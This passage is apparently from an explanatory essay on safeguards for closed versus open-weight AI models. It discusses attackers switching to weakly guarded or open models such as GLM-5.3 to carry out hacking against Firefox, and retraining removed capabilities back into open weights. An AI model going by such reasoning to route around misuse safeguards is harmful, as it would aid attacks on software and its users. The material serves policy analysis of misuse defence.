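People who think safeguards on closed models are worthwhile have reason to want all providers to meet a common minimum. In the earlier example, a weakly guarded closed competitor to the 20-hour model might be able to complete 16-hour tasks. Strong safeguards on the 20-hour model would then block only tasks between 16 and 20 hours, however far behind the open models were. If the competitor adopted equally good safeguards, attackers would have to use the best open model. That would limit them to 14-hour tasks if it trailed by four months, and to 8-hour tasks if it trailed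 by ten.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a proposal of this kind. FAR.AI suggests governments could also use it to direct limited testing budgets to the weakest models and as a reference point for international agreements. Companies that host open models could meet such a standard too. GLM-5.3's hosts, including Z.ai, did not interrupt the attacks on Firefox, so they could do more to stop misuse. But a standard for services would not affect anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware.

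Open-weight developers can limit a model's harmful abilities before publishing its weights. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Even so, Ament and colleagues thought, based on early benchmark results, that the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like theirs. Someone with the weights might also be able to train the ability back in.

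Safeguards on closed models add little protection when an equally good open model already provides the same capability. Providers could therefore relax safeguards as open models catch up, which would reduce the burden on defenders and other honest users with little loss of safety. They would have to judge each field separately, since an open model may be a good substitute in hacking but a poor one in biology.

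The fact that attackers can switch models does not justify publishing one that is better than any they can already get. The argument from switching depends on an equally capable alternative, and the first open release at a new level of capability gives everyone that alternative. Every other provider's safeguards then protect less. If a competitor is going to publish an equal model next month, waiting may gain only a month. But if several developers publish early because each expects the others to, defenders lose months that the developers could have given them by all waiting.
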